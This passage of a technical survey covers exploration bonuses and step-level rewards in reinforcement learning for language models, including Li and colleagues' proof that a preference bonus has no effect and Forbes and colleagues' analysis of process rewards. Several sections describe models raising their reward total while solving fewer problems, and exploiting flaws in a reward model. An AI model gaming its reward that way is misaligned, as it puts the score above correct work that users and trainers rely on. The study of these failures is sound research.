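Without the third filter, the model scored lower with the bonus than with no bonus. Before reinforcement learning began, the network gave high novelty ratings to Python code and its supposed output, as well as to unusual reasoning and technical terms. The lower scores are consistent with the bonus drawing the model toward such content, but a noisy bonus can also disrupt learning without having that effect. The filter works only if the designer knows in advance which content is irrelevant, and the same is true of leaving the TV pictures out of a potential.

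On Spider, MERCI raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries from 82.9 per cent with GRPO to 85.6 per cent. This gain is less than a quarter of what the model lost during GRPO training.

### A bonus that has no effect

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe the opposite failure, in which a bonus leaves the policy unchanged because it does nothing. This failure occurs in learning from human preferences, where people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The policy then maximises its average score minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model.

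Earlier work tried to make the reward model optimistic about untried answers. While fitting the comparisons, the reward model also had to increase

max over π of [ average score of π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

which is the best result that any policy could achieve with its scores. Lemma 3.1 of Li and colleagues states that this bonus leads to the same set of policies as no bonus.

The proof starts from the known solution of the inner maximisation. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Conversely, one can recover the scores from the policy:

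score(y) = β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + a constant for the question

The proof drops the constant because it affects neither the comparisons between answers nor the best policy. The bonus then becomes β times the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over answers from the reference model. Weighting each ratio by π_ref leaves the sum of π over all answers, so the average is always 1 and the bonus is zero for every policy.

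Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. For a policy that splits evenly between them, the ratio of policy probability to reference probability, averaged under the reference model, is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.5/0.1) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For a policy with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.99 + 0.01, which is also 1, so the bonus is the same for both policies.

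The result depends on how one fixes the constant. Shicong Cen and colleagues require the scores to average zero over a chosen distribution of answers. Under that condition, the bonus favours making those answers less likely. Li and colleagues object that in practice this method uses rejected answers, which don't satisfy the condition. They accept that the earlier methods can work as implemented, because the approximations used in those methods change the formula. When they trained with the formula exactly as written, they got the same win rates against the starting model as without a bonus, 78.42 per cent for one model and 73.11 per cent for another. They also prove that with several other measures of divergence, the same kind of bonus pulls the policy towards the reference model.

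Their remedy is to let the score inside the bonus depend on the reference probability too, in a way that offsets this pull. One of the resulting bonuses is

−Σ π_ref(y) π(y)

In the example, the bonus is −0.82 for a policy that copies the reference model and −0.50 for one that splits probability evenly across the answers, so it rewards moving towards rarer answers. In training, Li and colleagues apply it only to rejected answers, to avoid making preferred ones less likely.

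Three versions of the remedy raised the two win rates to 79.7–81.0 and 74.3–75.0 per cent. The gain was larger on mathematics, where training used only questions that the reference model had failed to answer in two tries. The average share of test problems solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 56.9 to 61.9–62.8 per cent. But the variety of wording in the preference experiment hardly changed, with the proportion of distinct word pairs at 0.270 without the bonus and 0.269–0.274 with it.

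Li and colleagues prove that their bonus favours rare answers, but they don't prove that it preserves the optimal policy. They found that performance fell when the bonus was weighted too heavily.

### Rewards for single steps of reasoning

Designers sometimes supplement the checker with a process reward model, which scores every step of the reasoning. These scores measure how good a step looks, not how novel it is. But like novelty bonuses, they add to the reward, so a model can increase its total while getting fewer answers right. If a right answer earns 1 and each good step earns 1, a right answer with three good steps totals 4, while a wrong answer with nine totals 9.

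In their 2026 work on language models, Forbes and colleagues looked for this problem in about 84,000 graded answers to 5,750 questions. They added each answer's step scores to its score from the checker, then marked the answer or answers with the highest total for each question. About 30 per cent of the marked answers were wrong. Of all answers, 44.8 per cent were right but scored below the highest total for their question. The second figure overstates the danger, because a right answer may have scored below another right answer with more steps.

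After correction with their versions of GRM and ADOPS, every right answer had the highest total for its question and no wrong answer did. An earlier correction, DELTA, still gave the highest total to wrong answers that made up 13.5 per cent of the whole set. GRM's perfect result was guaranteed, because subtracting the average makes the step scores add up to zero and leaves only the checker's score.

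This preserves the ranking of whole answers, but GRPO in its usual form uses only whole-answer totals, so it would learn nothing from the step scores. An algorithm that credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards could use them, but the adjustment can then favor a wrong answer. Suppose the first two steps each score 1, and the last step either scores −1 and gives the right answer or scores 1 and gives a wrong one. The average scores are 1/3 and 1, so the last step earns −1 − 1/3 + 1 = −1/3 if the answer is right and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 if it is wrong. The wrong ending earns more because the average being subtracted depends on the last step's own score. PBIM would give the last step a bonus of −2 in both cases, which would keep the right ending ahead.

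The same algebra applies to novelty bonuses, since it doesn't depend on what the added reward measures. The protection of the checker's score carries over, but the exploration does not. GRM would cancel a novelty bonus over each answer. The new ADOPS would make all correct answers tie, which removes the advantage that CDE and MERCI give to unusual ones.

### Newer approaches

Jin and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, redistributes GRPO's advantages instead of adding a reward. The redistribution depends on how unlikely an answer is compared with others to the same question and how often the model gets that question right. A bound keeps advantages positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, and the total size of the advantages in each group stays roughly constant. Jin and colleagues report that models solved more problems across repeated tries and gave more right answers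 overall.

Another option is to train directly for at least one success in K tries. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an alternative to exploration bonuses, which need careful tuning against the task reward. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This rises with p, so the best policy for any single question is still to answer correctly every time, but the objective changes how much each question counts. The benefit of a small increase in p is proportional to K(1 − p)^(K−1), which for K = 8 is about 3.8 at p = 0.1 and almost zero at p = 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model usually fails. The objective rewards all right answers to a question equally, so any variety in the answers has to come from what helps on the hard questions.

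All these methods except the preference bonus need a checker that grades answers correctly. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) leaves open how to encourage exploration without such a checker while preventing the model from exploiting flaws in its reward. Without a checker, a cap like CDE's would limit the bonus relative to a reward model's score, which can itself be wrong. The reward model would probably make most of its errors on answers unlike any in its training data.
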